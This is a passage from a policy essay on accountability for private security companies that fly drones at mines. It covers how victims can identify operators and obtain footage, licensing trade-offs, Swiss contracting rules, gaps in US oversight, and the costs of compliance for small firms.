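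Victims also need to know whom to claim against. Leigh Day, a law firm that represents people injured around mines, says that security guards who use disproportionate violence often go unidentified and unpunished. A State Department panel recommended putting a readable number on each convoy vehicle in Iraq. The department argued that its tracking systems and cameras served the same purpose, but GAO disagreed because those systems helped officials, not Iraqis on the street. A drone is even harder to identify from the ground, especially at night. Many drones now broadcast an identification signal, but it is of little use to a victim who cannot also find out who operates the drone.

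She then needs the recording. European data protection law lets people ask a company for a copy of footage of themselves, though exceptions apply. American law lets courts order a company in the United States to produce documents for a foreign case. A court in Colorado did so for Elmer Campos, a Peruvian whom police had shot during a protest against a Newmont mining project. A licence could make this much simpler by requiring the company to give an injured person the relevant log within, say, 30 days.

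### Would the rules make things worse?

Requiring a licence from the mining country would partly answer critics who argue that strict rules drive buyers to worse sellers, since it would apply to every seller. The mine owner should also be liable for hiring an unlicensed one. But the mine might simply replace drones with soldiers. In West Africa, where mines already fly surveillance drones, mine operators have asked for military protection. *Africa mine operators launch drones to detect wildcat miners*, a Reuters report in Kuwait Times, says Ghanaian officials wanted mines to pay about $18,000 a day for each contingent of fewer than 50 soldiers. The 25 Skunks, at about A$50,000 each in 2014, cost roughly as much as two months of one contingent, before any pilot's pay. Moderate rules would not cancel such a large price advantage. Where a government offers soldiers cheaply, though, tighter drone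 rules could lead mines to use more of them.

The state is often the customer and may not want to restrain its own contractor, but it can at least set itself binding rules in advance. When Swiss federal bodies hire security companies for work abroad, the *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* requires contracts under which the companies identify their staff, submit reports and immediately replace unsuitable people. Swiss missions in unstable places may hire only members of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), and the Swiss foreign ministry says this has persuaded several companies to join.

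The American record is less encouraging. The Pentagon set up an oversight framework in 2009 but did not monitor compliance, according to Air Force Times' *DOD really has no idea who it's hired to do private security* (2021). GAO's *Private Security Contractors* (2021) found that the department could not identify which of its contractors were armed. Auditors who report to the legislature discovered these failures, so their access matters as much as the contract terms. Oversight through contracts and audits is weakest where a government has no independent auditor and hires a company precisely to avoid scrutiny, as may have happened in Haiti.

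The need for secrecy is a harder objection. ICT4Peace's *Accountability and Transparency in ICT Practices for PSCs*, part of its toolkit with ICoCA, acknowledges that security companies have to balance openness against protecting information that could endanger their operations or clients. A mine has good reason to hide its patrol routes, but much less reason to hide how many people its drones shot last year. Regulators could therefore see everything in confidence, while victims could see the records of their own incident and the public could see totals and the names of companies that break the rules.

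Officials do not always accept even that much. Swissinfo's *First overseas ban for Swiss-based private security firm* reported that when Switzerland first banned a company's work abroad, it withheld the company's name and the reasons for the ban. Other customers could not learn from the decision, and nobody outside the government could judge it. Customers that invoke national security can usually withhold even more, and the proposed tiers would not stop them.

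Small companies would find these duties expensive. ICT4Peace lists cost among their main difficulties, and ICoCA says most security companies lack the knowledge to use advanced technology responsibly. The duties could depend on the force a company uses, so that a firm with two unarmed guards and a camera would need no custodian or cap on drones. Companies could also share a logging service. Companies that cannot afford insurance for injuries such as blindness should not use plastic bullets.

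That reply holds for armed drones, but large foreign companies could absorb the cost more easily than local ones. Guard work is also an important source of jobs in many poor countries, and participants in ICoCA's 2025 workshop warned that companies that replace local guards with drones may lose the acceptance they gained by employing local people. A licensing system that favoured the largest drone operators could speed up that replacement and leave fewer people at the mine who know the footpath and who uses it.
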